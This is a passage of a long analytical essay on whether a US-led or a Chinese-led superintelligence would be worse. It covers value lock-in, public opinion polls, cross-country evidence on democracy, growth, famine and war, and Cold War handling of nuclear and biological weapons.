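One commenter objected that Delaney treats the values of today's CCP as permanent, although the outlook of China's leaders has changed greatly several times in the past century. Delaney replied that a superintelligence could prevent further change, a worry known as lock-in. Lock-in is the main reason people think the choice between two present-day governments could matter for thousands of years.

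Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values perfectly, far into the future. They argue it would also be technically feasible to build institutions, run by AGI, that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years.

Human institutions can't do this, because the people in them die. Mao could not make his successors share his views, and within a few years of his death they were dismantling his economic system. An AI system does not age. Its operators can make exact copies of it, compare the copies to detect drift, and have it supervise the training of its replacements. If such systems also did the work of the police and the army, nobody would be left who could force a change.

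A regime with a 2% chance of ending each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI reduced that chance to 0.01%, the regime would last 10,000 years on average, and any good or harm it did each year would add up over 200 times as many years.

But a country could lead in AI without locking in its values. *What is lock-in?* collects definitions, including a strict one from Jess Riedel, under which values are locked in if an AGI-run world order has a single decision-making agency at the top and that agency's values never change. A country that was a year ahead would still have to gain control of the rest of the world to lock in its values in this sense, though its government could entrench itself at home with much less power.

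Lock-in also bears on Delaney's hope that a secure party would loosen its control. He concedes that past autocracies have rarely done so, even when firmly entrenched, and adds that free speech may be worth less to people if nothing they say can change anything. Melnick and colleagues also find that freedoms decline the longer a leader stays in power, which counts against his hope. In his favour, the CCP interferes much less in most people's lives than it did under Mao, and no past ruler has been as secure as one with an obedient superintelligence would be. The historical record is therefore a poor test of what such a ruler would do, but it gives us no reason to expect generosity.

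A democracy could lock in bad values too. If American voters had been able to fix their values permanently in 1900, most American women might still be unable to vote in national elections. Some writers therefore want a "long reflection", in which humanity would postpone irreversible decisions until it had thought carefully about what it wants. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that many people would not take part with an open mind. It cites research in which around 20% of people in Western societies did not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. In the World Values Survey, 30% of Americans said they would keep their religious beliefs when science contradicted them.

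The same essay argues that the main worry may be fanatics rather than political systems. Earlier writers, such as the economist Bryan Caplan in 2008, focused on totalitarian governments that become stable. The essay defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain, see their opponents as evil, and will use any violence to win. Such people can create or take over political systems, and an AI that faithfully served one of them could be worse than an AI that nobody controlled. This weakens the link between regime type and long-run outcomes, but regime type still matters because democratic institutions make it harder for fanatics to take power and easier to remove them.

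### Would Western values survive the transition?

Delaney's comparison assumes that the United States would still be a liberal democracy after building superintelligence. Several commenters doubted this. One pointed to democratic backsliding, and an AI-enabled coup could also end US democracy. Another expected the economics of AGI to concentrate power wherever the transition began. He also feared that Western subcultures would break away into AI-run enclaves or space colonies and govern themselves however they liked. He thought he might slightly prefer a CCP-led future to a US-led one, despite his family's history with the party, though he considered both very risky.

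Delaney answered that a democracy at risk of backsliding is still better than a country that is already autocratic. That is correct if backsliding would produce an equally bad autocracy. But an American autocracy might be better or worse than a Chinese one, and a commenter suggested that an American-led future was more likely to be either extremely good or extremely bad. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes could then prefer a more predictable Chinese-led future, even if it was worse on average.

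Another commenter argued that if a few people end up with power in either case, the outcome depends on what those people are like, and above all on how they decide what to do. A ruler who doubts his own judgment and seeks out criticism might eventually reach good values, while a confident one might never look for them. Regime type would then matter mostly because it affects what kind of people gain power.

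A country with good values at home may also still treat foreigners badly. An Indonesian reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* pointed out that the United States presented liberal democracy as a way to free everyone while supporting Indonesia's anti-communist purges of 1965–66, in which between 500,000 and a million people died. Moral progress within the United States did not help the victims, who had no vote there.

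### Taiwan, and separating culture from regime

If the CCP's rule is harsh because of Chinese culture, a change of regime would not help, and we could learn little about other autocracies from China. Delaney argues against this cultural explanation using Taiwan, which shares much of China's cultural heritage but has democratic institutions. He says Taiwan does much better on liberalism, pluralism and moral innovation, and infers that the problem is the system of government the CCP has imposed.

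A commenter on Delaney's essay compared scores from the World Happiness Report, in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. Taiwan scored about 6.7, South Korea 6.0 and China 5.9, which put China 68th of 147 countries and ahead of some poorer democracies. A 2023 Ipsos poll ranked China first, but Ipsos surveyed people online, which leaves out many of the rural poor. The World Happiness Report uses phone and face-to-face interviews. Its scores fit Delaney's view that life under the CCP could be fairly good on average. They also suggest that people in a Chinese society can be happier under a democracy, although Taiwan's much greater wealth per person probably explains part of the gap.

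Taiwan shows quite convincingly that Chinese culture is compatible with liberal democracy. It is weaker evidence that democracy caused its other differences from China. Taiwan is also richer and far smaller, and it has long depended on American protection, which gave its rulers a reason to care what Americans thought of them. It was a one-party state under martial law until 1987. Its rulers then gave up their monopoly on power, so an entrenched party can sometimes liberalise. But those rulers faced an opposition movement and needed foreign support, and AI might free a future ruler from both pressures.

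The contrast between the two Koreas is starker. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that South Koreans are now more than 20 times wealthier than North Koreans, though the two populations shared a culture and a state until the mid-20th century. Here too, regime type is only part of the explanation. South Korea grew very fast for decades under authoritarian rulers, so the gap is better evidence of differences between kinds of autocracy than of the benefits of elections.

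### Who would share the gains

A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* expected a nominally socialist China to share AI's wealth more equally. His main evidence was that American productivity had grown over about 50 years while working-class wages stagnated and the very rich gained most. He thought fair distribution was at least 100 times as important as free speech.

The commenter who cited Xi's opposition to "welfarism" (handouts such as subsidised health care and pensions) also gave him some credit. Xi has run a "Common Prosperity" campaign against inequality and claims to have ended extreme poverty, which the commenter thought exaggerated but still commendable. But he tells young people to "eat bitterness" because hardship builds character. This is one commenter's summary of Xi's views, and China cannot yet afford generous pensions for everyone. Xi might be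 less strict if AI made the country enormously rich.

The total amount of wealth could matter more than how equally a government shared it. If AI made an economy 50 times larger, a government that gave the public just 4% of output would be giving it twice what the whole economy produces today. Another commenter on Delaney's essay hoped that almost anyone would be that generous when it cost so little, and noted that people in economics experiments often give money to strangers for nothing in return. But these sums are small, and people who receive gifts from a ruler cannot demand that the gifts continue.

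Regime type matters most for distribution when a government no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes. Under selectorate theory, such a government would provide for them only if it needed their votes. Delaney made much the same point in a reply. He thought the CCP would probably still care enough to provide for people who had become economically useless, but he would be more surprised if the United States let them fall into deep poverty than if China did. American inequality suggests that voters would get less than an equal share, but it doesn't show that a state without voters would give people more.

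Whether a democracy or an autocracy led, people in other countries would have to rely on goodwill or bargaining. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 51% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries and 7% expected it to narrow it.

### How many people want to create hell

One commenter answered Delaney's point about Western philosophy by noting that some of the worst moral views are also common in the West, including the belief that certain people deserve eternal torment. Such beliefs could be catastrophic if a superintelligence could carry out any wish. A researcher who had just helped survey people about this replied with contrary figures.

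*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a survey of 3,082 adults in China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Researchers asked participants whether they agreed that, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people "with extreme suffering forever". Two similar statements were that the participant would create such a system themselves and that the world should have one. To count as a consistent supporter, a person had to agree with one of these statements, choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved this.

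On the question about hell, 11–14% of participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan were consistent supporters, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The researcher told Delaney in a comment that the ranges across such statements were roughly 16–19% for China and 10–14% for the United States.

The results are disturbing, but they are weak evidence for a difference between China and the United States. The researchers kept only 1,084 participants after removing those who failed attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly or contradicted themselves. If these were spread evenly, there were about 180 per country, and the margin of error on a difference between two countries would be 7 or 8 points, which is larger than the gap of 5 or 6 points between China and the United States. The online samples also did not represent each country's population, and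 translation may have changed what the questions meant.

Careless answers were also a serious problem. Before the filtering, a quarter of Chinese participants said that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. Afterwards, the corresponding figure was 10%. The researchers say the filtering hardly changed the share of consistent supporters, because someone clicking at random would rarely give all the required answers.

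The results also don't divide neatly by regime or religion. Pakistan is not a liberal democracy, but its participants answered much like the British and Americans. Most people in China are atheist or agnostic, yet Chinese participants answered more like those in Saudi Arabia and Turkey. With six countries, the survey could not separate the effect of regime type from the effects of other differences between them.

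### Which country people want to lead

Polls have mostly asked people what they think of the American and Chinese governments, or whom they trust with AI, rather than which country they want to see lead. Ray, Vigers and Ritter, in *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*, report Gallup surveys from more than 130 countries in 2025. In the median country, 36% of people approved of China's leadership and 31% approved of America's. Net approval, which subtracts disapproval from approval, was −1 for China and −15 for the United States, the lowest American figure on record. In 45% of countries, both had negative net approval.

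Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) found a similar reversal, and also found that more people had confidence in Xi than in Trump. The Standard's *China overtakes the United States in global favorability*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that people viewed the United States more positively than China in only 6 of 36 countries.

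These polls reflect opinions of current governments much more than opinions of regime types. People who prefer China to Trump's America do not necessarily prefer autocracy to democracy. Approval of American leadership has ranged from 30% to 49% in the past two decades, depending largely on the president, while the constitution stayed the same. Approval of China's leadership has changed little. Of the four powers in Gallup's survey, Germany, a liberal democracy, had the highest approval at 48%, and Russia had the lowest at 26%.

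Questions about AI itself give a different ranking. In Pew Research Center's 25-country survey, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), the median share of people who trusted each to regulate AI effectively was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Interviews outside the United States took place between January and April 2025. America's general reputation has worsened since then, so its advantage over China may have shrunk. The question was also about regulation, and people could trust a country to regulate AI effectively even if it were far behind in developing it.

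Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a survey published in June 2026. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that respondents in 11 of the countries put China ahead in AI, and that the poll did not cover China. But according to The Next Web, respondents trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese models, with American models just behind. Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust. Japan's place near the top suggests that many people would rather rely on a country that is not trying to dominate the field, though it may just reflect Japan's good reputation for manufacturing.

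In these surveys, pollsters asked only Americans directly about leading in AI. Pew Research Center found that 43% of them thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 26% of those under 30. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead, although most estimates of model quality put the United States ahead. Pew did not ask whether respondents wanted the United States to lead because it is a democracy or because it is their country.

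Americans also seem to care more about safety than about leading when pollsters make them choose. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by his firm, Change Research. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when told it might mean giving up the lead to China. Answers to a forced choice like this depend a good deal on the wording, and voters who have not lost a lead may underestimate how much they would mind losing it.

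Attitudes like these are a better guide to what a democracy will do than to what an autocracy will do, because elected leaders need far more people's support. Even in a democracy, policy may not follow public opinion. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, finds that 41% of Americans think federal regulation of AI will not go far enough and 27% think it will go too far. Yet Amodei complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest rules. People's trust in their government is also a poor guide to whether it is democratic. Only 31% of Americans trusted theirs to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% of people in Singapore, where one party has governed since independence.

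For the same reason, the survey about hell may be more relevant to American policy than to Chinese policy. A tenth of American voters can influence elections if they want something badly enough, and politicians may court them. Chinese policy depends much more on what a few dozen senior officials believe, and no one has surveyed them on whether evil people should suffer forever.

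## Cross-country statistics on democracies and autocracies

Governments' past behavior is easier to study than what their citizens or officials want. Researchers have collected decades of figures on income, health, killings and wars for nearly every country, so they can compare democracies and autocracies without relying only on the United States and China.

### Economic growth

Democracies are richer on average, but wealth may help democracy survive, and a third factor could cause both. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) therefore examines what happened when countries changed regime. Its data cover 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, with 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it. Countries often democratise during a slump, and the recovery that follows could look like a benefit of democracy. To avoid this error, the paper compares countries whose GDP per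 person had followed similar paths in the preceding four years. It also allows for permanent differences between countries and for good and bad years worldwide.

"Democracy Does Cause Growth" (Acemoglu et al., 2019) estimates that democracy adds about 0.79% to GDP per person in a given year, and that 96.3% of any gain carries over into the next year. The gains therefore build up to 0.787 / (1 − 0.963), or about 21%, most of it within 25 to 30 years. The confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 35%. Two other methods gave results of 20–25%. One used regional waves of democratisation to predict when a country would change regime, so that the country's own economic troubles would not distort the result.

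Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, used the same data but let worldwide trends, such as new technology, affect some countries more than others. The long-run effect of democracy fell to between 4% and 6% and was at best marginally significant. The two sets of results differ mostly in how long the benefits last. The immediate effect was, if anything, slightly larger in Pesaran and Smith's version, but economies returned to their usual path much faster. In one estimate, only about 84% of a gain survives into the next year, so the gains add up to less than 6%.

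Others have found the result fragile. Eberhardt's *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment* showed that dropping a small number of observations could change it. His method, which lets the effect differ between countries, still gives a positive effect, but about half as large. Jiao (2026), in *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression*, removed outliers from the version based on regional waves and could no longer rule out an effect of zero, but found little sign that democracy harms growth.

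Some reanalyses support the original paper. Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics*, corrected a known bias in the original paper's methods and got substantially higher estimates. Like Pesaran and Smith, *Inference in Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2020) allows worldwide shocks to affect countries differently. It uses a different technique and reports long-run effects of 12–28%.

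Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, reached the opposite conclusion about this century. They estimated that raising a country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index by one standard deviation (about the difference between Mexico and Denmark) lowered its annual growth by 2 percentage points between 2001 and 2019. China and the United States are three standard deviations apart, so regime type alone would account for a 6-point difference in their annual growth. That is hard to believe, given how much their incomes differed at the start of the century.

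Narita and Sudo predict how democratic a country is now from historical factors, such as the death rates of early European settlers or which crops it grows. This works only if these factors affect recent growth solely through democracy. Places where many settlers died may still have diseases that hold back their economies, and Narita and Sudo acknowledge that none of their five predictors is ideal. They argue that the five should err in different directions, yet all give a negative effect of democracy on growth. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025) attributes the slower growth to populism and protectionism, which reduced trade and investment.

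Part of the trouble is that there are few countries and their economies are noisy. In *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, Doucette (2024) counts more than 1,100 cross-national studies of democracy's effects since 2000 and asks whether such studies can reliably detect an effect. Acemoglu and his coauthors' main estimate has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true effect were 10%, a study with that standard error would find a statistically significant result only about 30% of the time, and any significant positive estimate would be around 14% or more, which is higher than the true effect.

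*Does democracy cause growth?* describes an older survey that pooled 483 estimates from 84 studies. The survey found that democracy had no direct effect on growth, but had positive indirect effects through education, lower inflation, political stability and economic freedom. Overall, the evidence suggests that democracy brings a modest benefit or none, and the case that it slows growth is weaker.

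### Can we trust autocracies' figures?

Most of these studies rely on official GDP figures, which governments can inflate. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2021) checks these figures against satellite measurements of light at night, which rises with economic activity and is hard to fake. In data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, the same increase in light corresponded to more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez concludes that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%, so one that grew by 2% would report about 2.7%.

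Such errors compound over time. An autocracy that reports growth of 8% a year for 20 years is claiming that its economy has become 4.7 times as big. If it overstates each year's growth by 35%, the economy is really just over three times as big.

The gap is wider where governments have more reason to exaggerate or less to stop them, as we would expect if they were lying. But countries also differ in how much light they produce per dollar of output, and economists who allow for this get much lower estimates of manipulation. The 35% is an average, so we can't use it to judge how accurate China's figures are.

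If autocracies do exaggerate their growth, official figures make democracies look worse by comparison, and Acemoglu and his coauthors may have underestimated the benefits of democracy. But exaggeration doesn't explain why Narita finds slower growth in democracies, because he finds the same when he measures growth by night lights.

### Health and famine

In Acemoglu and his coauthors' data, child mortality averaged 33 per 1,000 births in democracies and 77 in autocracies, but the democracies were also about four times as rich. In a better-controlled study from 2012, Masayuki Kudamatsu used surveys to compare babies born to the same African mothers before and after their country democratised. A baby's chance of dying fell by 1.2 percentage points after democratisation, or 12% of the average rate. Differences between families can't explain this fall, although other changes at the time might.

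This is what selectorate theory predicts, since clinics and clean water are public goods. But Michael Ross pointed out in a 2006 paper that earlier studies had left out many autocracies with good health records because their data were incomplete. When he filled in the missing figures and allowed for worldwide improvements in health, he found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child mortality.

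The best-known claim about democracy and survival comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He argued that famines are fairly easy to prevent once a government knows about them and wants to act, because even a poor state can usually afford to give food or paid work to the people at risk. A free press informs the government about where people are starving, and the need to win elections gives it a reason to help them.

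India and China are his main examples. India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's in 1943 since it became independent in 1947. China's Great Leap Forward led to a famine between 1959 and 1961 that killed perhaps 30 million people, though estimates vary by tens of millions. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and no newspaper or opposition party could contradict them.

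Critics such as Olivier Rubin have proposed counterexamples, including Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether they refute Sen's claim depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy, but none killed nearly as many people as China's famine. A more serious problem is that most democracies are too rich to have famines under any government, so relatively few cases test the claim.

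Sen did not think that democracy prevents ordinary hunger. In 1989, he and Jean Drèze calculated that India had nearly 4 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's death rate. Every eight years, these extra deaths equaled the toll of China's famine. Elections and newspapers are effective against sudden, visible disasters but much less effective against a steady loss of life that never makes the news.

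### Mass killing

Rudolph Rummel tried to count the people governments killed outside combat in the 20th century. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated a total of about 169 million up to 1987. He attributed 138 million to totalitarian regimes, 29 million to other authoritarian regimes and 2 million to democracies.

Rummel's totals are unreliable. He collected published estimates of very uneven quality and chose figures from within their range, and his 62 million for the Soviet Union is far above what most historians have accepted since the Soviet archives opened. But even quartering the totalitarian figure would not change which regimes rank worst. A few regimes account for most of the deaths, so most autocracies never killed on a comparable scale.

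In a narrower study in 2003, Barbara Harff examined 126 cases of civil war or regime collapse between 1955 and 1997 and asked why 35 of them led to genocide or political mass murder. The odds were about three and a half times as high under autocracies as under democracies. Earlier genocides, an ideology that excluded some groups, and rule by an ethnic minority also raised the odds. Her method avoids comparing peaceful countries with countries in crisis, but 35 cases are too few to separate the effects of her six overlapping causes precisely.

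In a later study of repression from 1976 to 1996, Christian Davenport and David Armstrong found that the level of democracy had no discernible effect until a country was fairly democratic, after which more democracy meant less repression. Researchers have also found that governments often kill civilians to defeat guerrillas who depend on civilian support, so the kind of war a state is fighting matters as well as its regime.

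### War

Democracies seldom fight wars against each other. This is one of the most robust findings in political science, though something other than democracy could still explain it. Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated in 2021 that, to explain it, a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of countries. They considered the finding at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

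Their calculation doesn't show why democracies stay at peace with one another. Many of them were allies against the Soviet Union, and Erik Gartzke has argued that free markets and shared interests matter more than elections. The finding is also only about pairs of democracies, so it doesn't apply to relations between the United States and China. It suggests, though, that members of a democratic coalition would be unlikely to go to war with one another over who controlled its AI.

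The evidence that democracies are more peaceful in general is much weaker than the evidence that they rarely fight each other, because they fight autocracies often enough to make up much of the difference. Autocracies also vary. Jessica Weeks found in 2012 that civilian regimes in which party leaders could hold the ruler to account started no more military conflicts than democracies, while military juntas and regimes dominated by one man started more. China belonged to the first group for decades after Mao. Xi has since weakened his colleagues' ability to restrain him, so it is less clear which group China belongs to now.

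### How democracies treat people who cannot vote in them

The finding about wars also leaves out much of what democracies do abroad. Researchers usually count only conflicts with many battle deaths, and covert operations have few. Lindsey O'Rourke's history of the Cold War lists more than 60 covert American attempts to change foreign governments. Some targeted elected leaders, as in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Guatemala then had decades of mostly military rule and a civil war in which about 200,000 people died.

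Colonial rule is the longest record of democracies governing people who had no vote. Britain was a democracy in 1943, but Indians could not vote for the Parliament in London, and Bengal's famine killed two to three million of them. Having to face voters at home did not lead the British government to protect them. Sen's claim still holds because he limits it to independent countries.

Rummel's figures also depend on how he counted deaths in colonies. He first attributed fewer than a million deaths to colonial rule, but raised this to 50 million after reading more about the Congo, which King Leopold II of Belgium ran as his private property. Autocracies such as imperial Germany also had colonies, so not all of these deaths can be attributed to democracies. But the increase was far larger than the 2 million deaths he had originally attributed to democracies.

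The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that domestic checks may do little to protect foreigners, even when all of them are working. Congress debated and authorised the war, the press was free, and voters re-elected President Bush the following year. The weapons of mass destruction he had given as the main reason for invading did not exist, and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the years that followed.

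Autocracies have often treated foreigners worse than democracies have. Nazi Germany and imperial Japan killed millions of civilians in the countries they occupied, and no opposition at home could expose them. In democracies, exposure sometimes led to action, though slowly. Journalists and campaigners publicised the atrocities in the Congo, and in 1908 the Belgian parliament took the colony away from the king. Democracies probably do treat foreigners better, but the advantage is smaller than it is for their own citizens, and it depends on whether voters find out about abuses and care.

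### Why autocracies vary more

An average can hide a wide range of results among autocracies. Mao and Deng Xiaoping led the same party in China, under much the same political system, but the economy grew much faster under Deng. People who defend autocracy on economic grounds usually mention rulers such as Deng, Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore or Paul Kagame in Rwanda. *Leader Value Added* notes that fast growth under these rulers has helped to justify their rule to audiences abroad.

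*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) compares economic growth in the five years before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy, so an unusual change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. In autocracies, a leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year, but the study found no detectable effect in democracies.

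Average growth did not change when a leader died, because some successors were better and others worse. China's economy grew 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's shrank 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and then grew 2.4% a year. Among autocracies, leaders affected growth most where there were no political parties or legislature to constrain them.

The result for democracies is less certain because only 22 of the leaders governed democracies, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in so few cases. But it fits with Democracy Action Lab's research review, *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025), which concludes that democracies have no intrinsic economic advantage but tend to grow more steadily.

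Variance in the quality of leaders usually matters little over the long run, because a good leader can repair much of what a bad one did, but it matters far more if one mistake can't be undone. Suppose we score leaders on how well they handle a dangerous technology, and the scores follow a bell curve in each system. The average is 50 in both, but the standard deviation is 10 in the democracy and 20 in the autocracy. Suppose also that a leader who scores below some threshold causes an irreversible disaster.

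| Score needed to avoid disaster | Chance of disaster under one leader, democracy | Chance of disaster under one leader, autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 40 | 16% | 31% |
| 60 | 84% | 69% |

If the threshold is 20, the chance that at least one of five successive leaders causes a disaster is about 0.7% in the democracy and 29% in the autocracy, although the average leader is equally good in both.

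The last row shows that this can reverse. When a problem is so hard that the average leader would fail, the system whose leaders vary more is more likely to succeed. People who expect nearly every government to lose control of superintelligence therefore can't use variance as an argument for a democratic lead. The argument is also weaker if a very good outcome would be just as permanent, because the autocracy in the example also has a better chance of an exceptionally good leader.

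### How much carries over to AI

These statistics describe a typical democracy and a typical autocracy. Acemoglu and his coauthors point out that by their measure, democratisation would bring North Korea closer to Bangladesh or Nepal, as they were in 2010, than to South Korea. None of the countries in the data had AI that could replace its workers, officials or soldiers, and very few were nearly as powerful as the United States or China. We have a lot of direct evidence about how those two governments behave, so the averages should count for less in their case. The averages are more useful for a country we know little about, or for predicting how a country would change if its regime did.

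The growth results matter least. Even the 21% estimate amounts to less than one percentage point of extra growth a year for 25 years, which is trivial in a contest that people expect to be decided within a few years. Faster growth also would not show that a country's government was more careful.

The results on famine and mass killing are more relevant, because they concern disasters that governments cause or fail to stop. But Sen's explanation of why democracies avoid famine requires journalists who can find out what is happening and rulers who can lose office over it. If a government used AI to avoid both scrutiny and removal from office, we would have no reason to expect people to be safer because it had once been democratic.

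Death has also limited what any single autocrat could do. Jones and Olken later studied assassination attempts on world leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found that successful assassinations of autocrats led, on average, to lasting moves towards democracy (Kellogg School of Management, 2008). The deaths of Mao and Machel gave China and Mozambique the chance to abandon disastrous policies. Lock-in would remove that chance, making the variance between autocrats more dangerous than it has been so far.

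For people outside the leading country, the closest precedents may be colonial rule and covert action, in which democracies had great power over people who could neither vote them out nor fight back effectively. A decisive lead in AI would put most of the world in that position. Belgium's parliament acted on the Congo only after the king had ruled it for more than 20 years, and the Congolese had no say in the decision.

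## How states have handled dangerous technology

Case histories can show who knew about a danger, whom they told, and what anyone did about it, which averages over many countries don't. Several times, a democracy and an autocracy have faced much the same technology within a few years of each other.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States built the atomic bomb in about as much secrecy as an autocracy could have managed. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion, and only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, asked about the project but dropped the matter at the secretary of war's request. He got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. By then, Stalin's spies had been reporting on the project for years.

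The United States decided to use the atomic bomb without public debate. On May 31, 1945, a committee of senior officials agreed to give Japan no warning and to aim for a war plant surrounded by workers' houses, according to notes published by the National Security Archive. The two bombs killed at least 110,000 people. In a Gallup poll that August, 85% of Americans approved of the bombings, so voters would probably not have stopped them if they had known beforehand.

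For the next four years no other country had the bomb, and some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built one. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended in 1947 that aggression be redefined so that the United States could strike first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Truman the report with those paragraphs bracketed for his attention, and did not argue against them. Truman did not adopt the proposal, and later wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". When General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, publicly recommended preventive war in 1950, the air force removed him from his post.

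Gentile attributes this restraint to doubts about what would justify an attack and to the American ideal of never striking first. *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate* also notes that surprise atomic attack seemed at odds with American constitutional practice. A dictator might not have had these scruples, but he would have faced the same practical obstacles. American bombers needed bases in countries such as Britain and Egypt. A 1949 study estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities would destroy only 30–40% of Soviet industry and might make the population more willing to fight. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

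No autocracy has ever had a nuclear monopoly, so we can't know how one would have behaved. The closest comparison is between the American and Soviet responses to China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. The Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow in 1963 about stopping the programme, and in 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react if Moscow attacked Chinese nuclear sites. Both superpowers had overwhelming nuclear superiority over China, and neither attacked. Democratic norms made preventive war harder to advocate in the United States, but they may not be why it didn't attack.

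The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have handed its bombs to an international agency once a system of inspections was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the plan for lessons that might apply to AI. One difficulty was that the plan required the leader's rival to submit to inspections while the leader was still armed.

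### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and the country destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. Outside pressure contributed to the decision. In 1968 about 6,000 sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and journalists and members of Congress had started questioning both chemical and biological weapons. But the United States also gave up little, because it already had nuclear weapons and did not want to encourage the spread of weapons that poorer countries could afford.

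The Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, about four months before the Soviet Union signed the convention banning such weapons, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The programme grew to 40–50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were on standby for a major war, and together they could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

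Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says that Soviet biologists helped bring about the program. Their field had fallen behind the West, and they promoted its military potential to get support for genetic engineering. Scientists in democracies also exaggerate the military value of their work, but journalists and legislators have some chance of finding out. The American papers on Nixon's 1969 decision to end the US offensive biological weapons program are mostly public, while the papers on the Soviet program are still secret.

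The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections because American and Soviet negotiators had removed them from the British draft. The West learned the scale of the Soviet programme only when one of its directors defected in 1989. Western leaders and officials then raised it with Moscow as many as 15 times in 14 months. Leitenberg cites Politburo documents proving that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme while he denied it, although his military was also lying to him. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992 and promised to dismiss the officials responsible, but left them in their jobs.

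The American record was also flawed. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Leitenberg, who interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, doubts that this affected Soviet decisions. The CIA also kept a few grams of shellfish toxin that Nixon had ordered it to destroy, which a Senate committee exposed about five years later, in 1975. The Soviet violation was far larger and lasted more than three times as long.

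### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter.

The Soviet military did not tell doctors in Sverdlovsk that they were dealing with anthrax, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests this may have led to deaths. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that laboratory tests confirmed anthrax only on April 11, but that victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after inhaling the spores. If the military had raised the alarm on the first day, doctors could have given many of them antibiotics before they had symptoms.

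Once the authorities knew it was anthrax, medical teams took antibiotics to patients' homes, and clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people considered eligible. But the government blamed contaminated meat, so police at checkpoints burned uninspected meat, and posters warned people not to eat it. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

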